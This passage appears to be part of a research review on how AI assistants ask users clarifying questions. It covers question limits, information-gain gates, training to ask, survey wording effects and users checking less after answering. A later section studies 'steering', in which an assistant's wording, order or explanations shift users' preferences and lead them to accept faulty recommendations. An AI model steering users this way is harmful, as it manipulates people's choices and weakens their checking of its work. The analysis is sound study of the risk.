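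The customers were simulated users who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Real people only checked the automatic scores and compared transcripts. The study therefore shows how the limits affected the assistants' work, but not how real customers would have felt about the limits or how much the questions would have interrupted their other work.

To measure the burden, Zhang and colleagues defined a *user-attention cost*, which adds up the following for every question in a conversation:

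1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10).

A language model scores the question's readability, *r*, from 0 to 20, based on whether it is clear, short, easy to answer and limited to one request. The model also scores the question's value, *v*, from 0 to 10, without access to the reply. For a high value, the answer must be missing from the conversation, impossible for the assistant to look up, necessary for the task, and something the user can supply. Each question carries a penalty of 1 to 3 units.

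Suppose "Near the venue or in the old town?" scores 18 for readability and 9 for value. Its cost is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. "When is the conference?" is just as easy to read, but the dates are in the user's calendar, so suppose it scores 1 for value. Its cost is then 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units.

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of transcripts to test whether the formula matched human judgment. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone matched their choice 74% of the time, and the number of words in the questions only 57%, little better than chance. Needless questions seem to have bothered the annotators more than long ones. But they only read the conversations, and someone who had to write the answers might mind long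 questions more.

The limits had these effects, averaged over the eight models and four areas:

| Most questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task reward (0–100) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |

The last column better shows how much assistants lose when their questions are limited. Assistants that asked nothing already earned most of the reward, and unlimited questions added only about 14 points. Assistants limited to one question missed half of that gain.

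Without a limit, a conversation took about 4.4 units of the user's attention. A limit of three questions saved 1.6 units but reduced the reward by 2.8 points, or roughly 1.8 points for each unit saved. The limit is worthwhile only for users who would give up more than that to save one unit of attention.

The savings exclude requests that company policy required, such as proof of identity, and there were more than three of these per conversation. If each of them also counts as one unit, the limits reduce the total by 17% to 38%. Assistants could also put several questions into one message, which counted as only one question against the limit. With a limit of one, 64% of messages contained several questions, compared with 52% without a limit. Even so, the number of separate questions fell by 68%.

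Telling the models to ask sparingly, without enforcing a limit, reduced the attention required by only 16%. The models also differed greatly in how much they gained from their questions. With no limit on questions in telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If each unit of attention is counted as a loss of three points of reward, the limit should be two or three questions for the three models that used their questions best and one for the other five.

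Limits on the number of questions worked less well on research tasks, in which a user remembered up to 20 clues about something the assistant had to find. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% on average and lowered performance by 3.1 points.

### Why estimating information gain did not help

Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate that estimates how much a question would reveal and lets the assistant ask it only if the estimate is high enough. Compared with unrestricted questioning, the attention cost rose from 29.5 to 30.7, on a scale where 100 stands for 15 units, and the reward fell from 49.4 to 47.4. This result fits poorly with the theory, which implies that such a rule should at least remove questions that reveal little.

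Before asking a question, the assistant's language model lists up to five things the user might want and gives each a probability. It then proposes up to four questions, predicts the replies to each, and calculates how those replies would change the probabilities. The gate allows the best question if it would raise the highest probability by more than 0.27 on average. This measure is simpler than the fall in entropy, but it also rewards certainty regardless of the task.

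For the Lisbon request, the gate would wrongly let the assistant ask about breakfast and block the question about the area, the only one that could change the booking. The most likely of the four goals has a probability of 0.4. A truthful answer about breakfast would raise the highest probability to 0.8 or 0.6, which average 0.7, so the average rise is 0.3. A truthful answer about the area would raise it to 0.57 or 0.67, which average 0.6 when weighted by how likely each answer is, so the average rise is only 0.2.

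The gate was also lenient. In a sample of 3,445 reviews, the best question passed the threshold 82% of the time. The gate didn't check confirmations or suggestions, and outside online shopping a question that still failed after two revisions went to the customer anyway. The gate's effect also depends on whether messages or questions are counted. With the gate, assistants sent slightly more messages but put fewer questions in each, so the number of separate questions fell from 5.4 to 4.6 per conversation.

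The gate's leniency explains why it saved no attention, but not why it chose poor questions. In a further test with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues enforced every refusal and raised the threshold to 0.50 and then 0.65. The number of questions fell from 3.4 to 1.7 and then 0.4, but the assistants earned 4.2 and 3.0 points less than under a plain limit that used the same amount of attention. When the gate and the limit were combined, the assistants asked as many questions as with the limit alone, but the questions were less valuable and the reward was 4.6 points lower for the same amount of attention. The gate's estimates for the questions it approved did not correlate with their value scores.

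OPEN also used information gain and did well with real people. But its only task was to predict what they liked, so any information about their taste was useful. It also kept its probabilities in a statistical model that it updated after each answer, whereas the gate relied on numbers that a language model made up for each question.

REVOIR scores questions by their effect on the outcome. In tests that also used simulated users, it needed fewer questions than rules based on information gain. The gate's poor result fits that pattern, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one way of estimating information gain and did not test any rule that estimates a question's effect on the reward. REVOIR's estimates might be just as unreliable for customer service.

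### Remembering what the user has said

Even with a limit, an assistant can still waste its one question on something the user has already mentioned. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added a *memory-guided review*. The program saves the user's replies word for word, along with a summary of the task and links to the evidence. Before the assistant asks a question, the same language model checks it against this record and approves, replaces or blocks it.

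Under the same limits, the review reduced the attention burden by a further 13%, while the reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike. On telecoms tasks with GPT-6-Astra, the rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% without the memory and 1% with it. Letting the model read more of the recent conversation instead reduced the rate only to 18%.

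The review adds about eight seconds of waiting per conversation, and it can block too much. In online shopping, it often treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. A list of available waist sizes, for example, doesn't show which size the shopper wears. Zhang and colleagues then required the review to give a proper reason for each block, which raised the reward by 5.2 points with three models. In a small trial on retail tasks, the same change seemed to lower the reward, so they used it only for online shopping.

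Asking too few useful questions was a bigger problem there than asking too many useless ones. Shoppers had about seven unstated requirements each, and even assistants with no limit discovered only 31% of them.

### Learning to ask by hiding details

M R and colleagues trained a model to ask for details missing from a request, then tested it with people. They started with detailed written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into at least 20 separate facts, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and wrote a short request from the rest. One request described a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds nearby. The hidden facts included that the sign showed a black horse and buggy and that the sky was blue.

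The assistant, a small model called Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who had the full description and answered only the assistant's questions. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden facts that another model found in it. In each round of training, the assistant had 32 conversations about each of eight requests, and training reinforced what it did in the conversations that recovered more hidden facts than the average for that request. The method needs only complete descriptions from which to hide facts, not records of real conversations.

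On new pictures, with one question per hidden fact, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the facts and the trained model 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training improved the model's questions, not its guesses.

M R and colleagues also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who stopped answering at a random point. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it had no clear advantage. With impatient users and one question allowed per hidden fact, it recovered 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. The simulated users' patience didn't depend on how good the questions were, which may be unrealistic.

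When the models could decide when to stop, they stopped too early. They could ask up to two questions per hidden fact, and each picture had about 8.6 hidden facts. With patient users, the model that had trained with them asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden facts, and the other version asked 4.8 fewer. Across the tests, recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points on average compared with asking one question per fact. This may be because the models didn't control the number of questions during training, so they never practised stopping. They stopped too early only by a score that ignores the burden of questions. With a large enough penalty for each question, the shorter conversations might have scored better.

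The researchers then ran a preregistered study, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. Each of the 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then drew the picture from the assistant's final description. Everyone did this six times, three times with the trained model and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. The averages per round were:

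| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people answered fewer questions and got closer matches, but they read and wrote more. Adjusted for differences between the pictures, its questions were 21 words longer and people's answers 17. The trained model asked fewer yes/no questions and more open ones, such as what to include in the background. People answered the open questions in fuller sentences and with fewer guesses. In the GATE study, by contrast, people found yes/no questions among the least demanding.

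A count of questions would therefore exaggerate how much work the trained model saved. Some of the time saved may also have been waiting time rather than effort, because the trained model generated only about half as much text per round, most of it reasoning that participants never saw. M R and colleagues did not ask participants how tiring they found the questions.

It is also hard to say how much better the pictures looked. Participants did not rate them. A program scored each picture's similarity to the photograph, and the gain is the increase in that score over a picture drawn from the participant's first request. The trained model's advantage is statistically clear but small.

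It is also unclear why people stopped sooner. M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they felt the assistant knew enough, but longer questions could also have tired them faster. The comparison was with an untrained version of a small model, so it doesn't show whether the training would improve on the best current assistants.

### Attributes first, examples later

People's willingness to answer may also depend on the question's form and timing. An assistant can ask about an attribute, such as the price or the area, or it can show examples and ask which the user prefers. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, compared the two in conversations about recommendations. They showed 328 people eight scenarios, in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to specific, and asked them to choose the system reply they preferred.

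Most people preferred questions about attributes when the user's wishes were vague. As the wishes became more specific, more people preferred concrete examples, and eventually most did. Only 21% thought attribute questions would be enough in every situation, and 25% thought examples would be.

Xia and colleagues then had people label the turns in a set of existing conversations where the system needed to learn more about the user's taste. The labellers chose a mix of attributes and examples for 47% of these turns, examples alone for 29% and attributes alone for 24%. In one conversation, the system first asks what kinds of films the user enjoys. After the user says they want something light-hearted, it asks them to choose between *What We Do in the Shadows* and *Jojo Rabbit*.

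The order makes sense for a hotel too. A user who has only said "a hotel in Lisbon" can easily name a budget or an area, while two hotels picked at random might both be unsuitable. Once the assistant knows that the user wants the old town for less than €150, it can show two hotels that fit, one with a view and one on a quiet street, and the user can choose without having thought of that difference beforehand.

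However, the participants chose between ready-made replies and did not answer the questions themselves. Their choices show which questions people prefer when they read them, but not which take less effort to answer or lead to better recommendations.

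## Studies with people: how questions change answers, preferences and checking

Xia and colleagues measured which form of question people prefer, but the form can also change the answer. *Steering* is a change in a user's answers, preferences or final outcome caused by which questions an assistant asks or how it asks them. It doesn't require intent, so a language model that happens to phrase a question in a one-sided way can steer users as much as a seller who wants a commission.

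An assistant can steer users in four ways. The wording of a question and the answers it offers can favour one reply, as in "Would you like to be within walking distance of the venue?" Order and emphasis can have the same effect, for example if the assistant always names the venue first. If the assistant never asks about something, it uses its own guess. Finally, answering a question can change how carefully the user checks the result, even if the answer was accurate and the assistant followed it.

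### Two ways to book the wrong hotel

Suppose the assistant asks the question about walking distance, and its wording leads one in five users who want the old town to choose the venue. Users who want the old town make up 30% of the total, so 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all users get the wrong hotel. The question is still worth asking, because 94% of users get the right area instead of 70%. But the assistant treats every answer as truthful, so it is certain each time, and nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake. The company's records are also misleading, because 76% of users now seem to want the venue when only 70% do. If the company uses those records to set the next prior, the assistant will have slightly less reason to ask.

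Now suppose the prior probability that a user wants a hotel near the venue is 95%, and each question lowers the score by 0.1. A truthful answer would raise the average score by only 0.05, so the assistant never asks. Of 1,000 users, 950 get the hotel they want, and all 50 who want the old town get the wrong one. This is correct under the rule of asking only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, because asking everyone would gain 50 points and lose 100. But the errors all affect people with the less common preference, who will probably have the same problem on their next trip. If they don't complain, the records will show all 1,000 bookings near the venue as successful.

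Better wording would help the 6%, but it can't help users whom the assistant never asks.

### Wording and answer options

Survey researchers study wording with *split-ballot experiments*, in which they give different versions of a question to comparable groups and compare the answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of the best-known ones. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) describes one in which they asked whether a law should make people lower their heating during a fuel shortage. Support was 38.3% when the question mentioned only the law and 29.4% when it added "or do you oppose such a law?"

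People also tend to agree with statements they are shown. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews an experiment in which one group judged the statement that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and another group judged the reverse. If wording made no difference, the share agreeing with the first statement would equal the share disagreeing with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and 43.2% disagreed with the second. An assistant that asks "You'd like to be near the venue, right?" invites the same bias.

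A list of answers can have a larger effect. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most prefer in a job. Some answered in their own words, and others chose from five options on a card. With the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, while only 21.3% of the open answers fitted the nearest equivalent. Chances for advancement accounted for 17.2% of answers with the card and 1.8% of open answers. The shares for high income and job security were almost the same in both versions.

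Nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five options. Many people mentioned pleasant work or good conditions, which were not on the card, yet all but 1% of those who saw the card chose one of its options. Schuman and Presser then rebuilt the list from the open answers, but the new list still covered only 58% of what people said when they answered freely. An assistant that offers "near the venue" and "old town" may likewise never learn that a user cares most about being close to the airport.

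The list also changed which preferences seemed to go together. With the card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. CAPE, the system that infers preferences on 15 criteria from five answers, depends on links of this kind. If a developer learned these links from multiple-choice answers, some of them could come from the choices offered.

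Some people answer even when they have no opinion. When Schuman and Presser asked people about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% gave an opinion. An explicit "no opinion" option reduced that share to 10% or less. Unlike CAPE's simulated users, real users with no preference may pick an answer to be helpful or to move on.

These experiments show that answers depend on how a question is asked, but they usually don't show which version is best. Kalton and Schuman point out that researchers can check a reported fact against records, but not an opinion. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-made list of answers sometimes classifies people better than an open question does. Here the same person might answer two versions of a question differently, which is a separate problem from differential item functioning, where groups respond differently to the same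 item.

### Order and emphasis

The order of the options usually matters less than their content. In four experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, interviewers read the options aloud in different orders. The first option gained about two percentage points at most, which was barely statistically significant. People also slightly favour the first option in written lists, though in some older experiments with spoken questions they favoured the last.

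A sequence of questions can have a much stronger effect, even on answers about facts. In one experiment, interviewers asked some people whether their family income was more than $5,000, then $7,500, and so on until they said no. With others, they started at $25,000 and worked down until the person said yes. In the group that started low, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the group that started high. One possible reason is that a hasty answer ends the sequence close to where it began.

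An assistant could easily make this mistake when estimating a user's budget. It may reach a lower estimate if it starts with "More than €80 a night?" than if it starts with "More than €300?" Each question looks fair on its own, so a reviewer who checks only single questions would miss the problem.

Earlier questions can also affect how people understand later ones. In two studies, one on abortion and one on driving standards, researchers asked a general question and a more specific one in both orders. Answers to the specific question stayed the same, but answers to the general one depended on which came first. Asking "Would you mind a 40-minute ride each morning?" before "Which area do you prefer?" could therefore change the answer about the area. Adaptive questioning makes this harder to detect because users get different sequences of questions, depending partly on their earlier answers.

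### When a person forms the preference while answering

So far, one could imagine that people have a settled preference and that some questions report it badly. Experiments on gambling choices suggest that there may be no single settled preference to report. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts. One pair was:

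- A 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- A 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet on its own. Anyone with a settled preference should put the higher price on the bet they chose, but many people chose the safer bet and then priced the riskier one higher. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

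Two further experiments changed the kind of price and the stakes. The last two columns show how often people gave the higher price to the bet they had not chosen:

| People | Price they gave | Money | After choosing the safer bet | After choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

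Most reversals went one way, whereas carelessness would produce them in both directions. In the first experiment, people who reversed rated their choices as just as strong as consistent people did. In the experiment with real money, participants saw each pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found such reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

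Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more. An assistant that asks "Which of these hotels do you prefer?" might therefore get a different ranking from one that asks "What is the most you would pay for each?" The effect may be weaker for hotels, which are more familiar than bets. If the two rankings conflict, neither is clearly the true one.

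### Wording chosen to move people's judgments

Some researchers have influenced people's answers to make them easier to learn from. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of results and an algorithm works out a scoring rule that would explain their choices. The algorithm relies on an assumption about how people choose. If the assumption is that they look only at immediate results, but they are judging the quality of a decision, the algorithm will learn the wrong rule. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the assumption.

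Participants learned the rules of a simple game in which a van drives around a grid. They lost a point for each move, and gained a point for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. They then watched short clips of drives in pairs and compared them. One assumption is that people favour the drive that scored more points during the clip, and the other is that they favour the drive whose moves were closer to the best possible play. The two can disagree because a drive can score more points despite worse moves.

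In the wording experiment, three groups of nine people differed only in the question they saw:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In other experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to use one of the two standards, or displayed the relevant number beside each drive. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each standard, without and with the attempt to influence people towards it:

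| Method | People per group | Points during the clip | Quality of the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |
| Training | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Number displayed | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |

Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices by about ten points, while asking about decision-making had no clear effect. The ten-point effect is less certain than the statistical tests indicate, because the wording groups were very small and the tests treated hundreds of choices from only nine people as separate evidence.

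A follow-up experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so luck affected the result. One new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. It did not clearly do so, but by one statistical measure it moved their choices towards the standard of good decision-making. Even researchers who choose a wording carefully may therefore fail to predict its effect.

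Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this influence useful because they aim to change how people express a goal, not the goal itself. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the team could check what the algorithm learned from their answers. In the first wording experiment, the algorithm more often learned rules that led to near-perfect driving when people answered either of the altered questions than when they answered the plain one.

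Even so, the participants did not always agree with the standard they applied. People trained on the standard that the better drive is always the one with more points so far rated how often they agreed with it on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Their average was 4.2, but three quarters of their choices followed the standard. That may be harmless in a game with known rules, but an assistant helping someone choose a hotel has no scoring rules to check against, and a user who follows its standard without agreeing with it may end up with a hotel they don't want.

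### The case for helping people form preferences

Asking users for a preference may not help if they don't have one yet. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that assistants should help such users form preferences. They draw on work by Bettman, Luce and Payne, who held that consumers construct many of their preferences as they choose. For example, someone buying hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, although it affects where the boots are safe to use. That buyer can't usefully answer a question about lug depth until the assistant explains it.

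The CoPref model of users divides the features of a product into three groups. Users can state a preference about some features, such as price, as soon as the assistant asks. For others they need to see examples, and for technical features they need an explanation. The same feature can fall into different groups for different people.

Saracay and colleagues tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. But any written preference counted as a success. The study didn't measure whether people would have given the same answer after different examples, or whether they would have liked the sweater.

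The team also built a benchmark, CoShop, in which assistants help simulated users find clothes, films or books. Each user has a target item but at first knows only some of their own preferences. The assistant can talk with the user for up to five turns, then recommends five items. The user picks one based on the preferences they know by then, and the pair succeeds if that item is the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it received every preference at the start, but users ended up with the target 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when users could answer any question and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested, which are older than today's best, helped users discover more than 54% of their preferences on average in any of the three areas.

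The transcripts show why. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, although it was allowed five. It used a fifth of its questions to ask users to confirm something they had already said clearly, such as whether a strong preference for mystery films was a requirement. The models seldom explained technical features unprompted, and when they showed examples, they often mentioned only the features the user already knew about. When the researchers replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

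A small study also suggests that explanations can help. In *Should We Tailor the Talk?* (Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju, 2025), 30 computer science students used an assistant to find research papers in either computer science or physics. One version of the assistant worked quickly, made frequent suggestions and offered buttons to accept them. The other was slower, explained its suggestions and asked before adding a preference. The students chose better papers with the slower version, particularly when they knew little about the subject. Those who knew the subject preferred the faster one. Performance improved further when students could switch between the two.

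### Telling help from influence

An explanation that helps someone form a preference can also determine which preference they form. An undecided traveller may choose the venue if the assistant says that the old town is a long ride from it, but may choose the old town if the assistant shows a picture of a square full of restaurants. Both messages can be accurate, and both would count as help in the sweater study.

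If 100 undecided travellers hear about both the ride and the restaurants, 70 might choose the venue when the ride comes first, but only 45 when the restaurants come first. The order would then decide the outcome for at least 25 of them, even though all 100 could state a clear preference afterwards. An assistant scored on how many travellers state a clear preference would get a perfect score with either order.

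Saracay and colleagues count a conversation as successful if the user picks the target item. This measure makes sense in their benchmark because the target exists before the conversation and a simulated user's new preference always matches it. CoPref also assumes that preferences never change once formed. It therefore can't represent an assistant that talks someone into the wrong preference, which critics of such help would worry about.

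Someone with that worry would instead ask for evidence that the preference stays much the same when the assistant gives an equally fair explanation in another order or with other examples, and that the user is still content with the choice after the trip. A company could test the first by varying the explanations at random, and the second by asking users later. Neither test is perfect, because a traveller who would be happy in either area may change their answer easily without losing anything, and people who never saw the other hotel may be content with a poor choice.

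Refusing to explain still influences users, because they then choose based on whatever they happen to know. But once an assistant helps form the preference it will act on, its questions change more than its own belief, so the proof that free information never lowers the expected score no longer applies.

### Why people check less after answering questions

Questions may affect what happens next even when users answer them accurately and the assistant follows their answers. In *Is That Clear?* (November 2026), 180 people used an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

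Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, a new door lock had to be installed within a week, but the person could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance and assembled versions to fit each person's answers. Of each person's three recommendations, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. A faulty recommendation might respect the person's wish to install the lock themselves but propose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

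The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two texts. They then either accepted the recommendation unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request. The averages were:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct ones accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty ones accepted | 39% | 52% |
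| Faulty ones in which the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Time spent reading before the decision page | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent on the decision page | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming the fault. People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and they saw less need to double-check its work. But their trust ratings did not differ significantly from the other group's, so a company that monitored only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

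The location of the fault also mattered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted the recommendation and 23% named the fault when it was in a part the assistant had asked about. When the fault was in the other part, 43% accepted the recommendation and 37% named the fault. Some people may have treated a whole part as settled because the assistant had asked about their preference for it, even though it hadn't asked about the requirement that the fault broke.

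The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, without making them worse at telling the two apart. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty ones was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Whether the change is harmful depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. In the experiment, two thirds of the recommendations were faulty. If only 10% were, the questions would lead people to accept about 13.5 more correct recommendations per hundred and 1.3 more faulty ones. That would be worthwhile unless accepting a faulty recommendation were more than about ten times as bad as revising a correct one.

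Part of the higher acceptance was also reasonable. Without questions, the assistant picked the open preferences at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. With questions, change requests based on personal taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of receiving a better-fitting recommendation. Giving a third group equally well-fitting recommendations without questions could separate the two. Reading times may also have been shorter because people who had answered questions had already thought about two of the three parts.

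The study's setting also limits how widely its result applies. Participants did not have to live in the apartment or use the lock. Every recommendation was about 200 words long, each question had two options, and every fault was a broken requirement. Other kinds of mistake may be even harder to notice. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a false statement about a product.

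Even without questions, people named the fault in only 38% of faulty recommendations. In the hotel example, users had to catch about 93% of mistakes for booking first and waiting for a correction to be better than asking. The two settings differ, but an assistant should not assume that users will catch nearly every mistake, especially on matters it has already asked them about.

### Safeguards

Balanced wording has the best evidence of any safeguard, though that evidence comes from surveys. Shaeffer and colleagues tested how much balance a question needs in two American telephone surveys, with about 970 and 1,170 people answering the question they studied. Some people heard whether the government "is or is not doing enough" to protect citizens' rights, while others heard both positions in full. In the first survey, 67.4% of those who heard the short version and 66.5% of those who heard the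 long one answered that it was doing enough. In the second, the figures were 64.2% and 63.6%. The short version worked as well as the long one, so an assistant can be fair without adding much reading, as in "Near the venue or in the old town?"

However, balance can't make a question completely neutral. In the driving game, answers to the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" already fitted one standard better than the other. Naming a specific alternative can also change what people are choosing between. For example, "Near the venue or somewhere livelier?" brings up nightlife, which the user may not have been thinking about.

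Varying the order of the options prevents the assistant from always favouring the same one, but the order can still affect each user's answer. The main benefit of varying it is that a company can measure this effect. If 76% of users chose the venue with one version of a question and 70% with another, the company would need about 850 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of two points, it would need about 8,000 per version. Samples of this size are feasible for stock questions, but not for a question that a language model writes for one conversation.

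Survey evidence suggests that people rarely go beyond the options in front of them, so adding "something else" to a list may not help much. An explicit "no opinion" option has better support, since it cut the number of opinions on unknown laws by at least two thirds. The Pew Research Center describes another remedy, in which researchers ask an open question in a pilot study and then turn the most common answers into a list. An assistant could also ask an open question first, and offer options only if the user has trouble answering. This would take the user more effort, and researchers have yet to test whether it reduces steering by assistants.

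Asking about rare but serious problems protects some of the people an assistant would otherwise never ask. Suppose 5% of users can't climb stairs, and an upstairs room without a lift scores −3 for them, while a suitable room scores 1. A truthful answer then raises the average score by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so the assistant should ask even if asking lowers the score by 0.1. It needs no special rule for this as long as the score reflects how bad the mistake would be. If the designers score every wrong room as 0, the answer adds only 0.05 and the assistant skips the question. None of the studies with people described here tests this safeguard.

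The total loss to the 5% who want the old town is too small to justify asking everyone, but the assistant could show users its guess: "I've booked near the venue. Reply 'old town' to change it." Suppose reading this line lowers each user's score by 0.01 and making a correction lowers it by 0.1. If everyone who wants the old town notices the line, the average score rises by 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.035. The average still rises if only a quarter of them notice.

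The checking experiment gives some reason for caution about this safeguard, because people who had the requirements on the screen still accepted half of the faulty recommendations after answering questions. *Is That Clear?* suggests showing which requirements the assistant has checked and which parts rest on assumptions, but warns that marking a whole subject as "covered" could make people check it even less. It also suggests asking users to compare the result with a particular requirement, which would take more of their attention. A third proposal is that the assistant recheck the parts it has asked about, because users are least likely to find mistakes there. The experiment tested none of these proposals, but the last would add little work for users.
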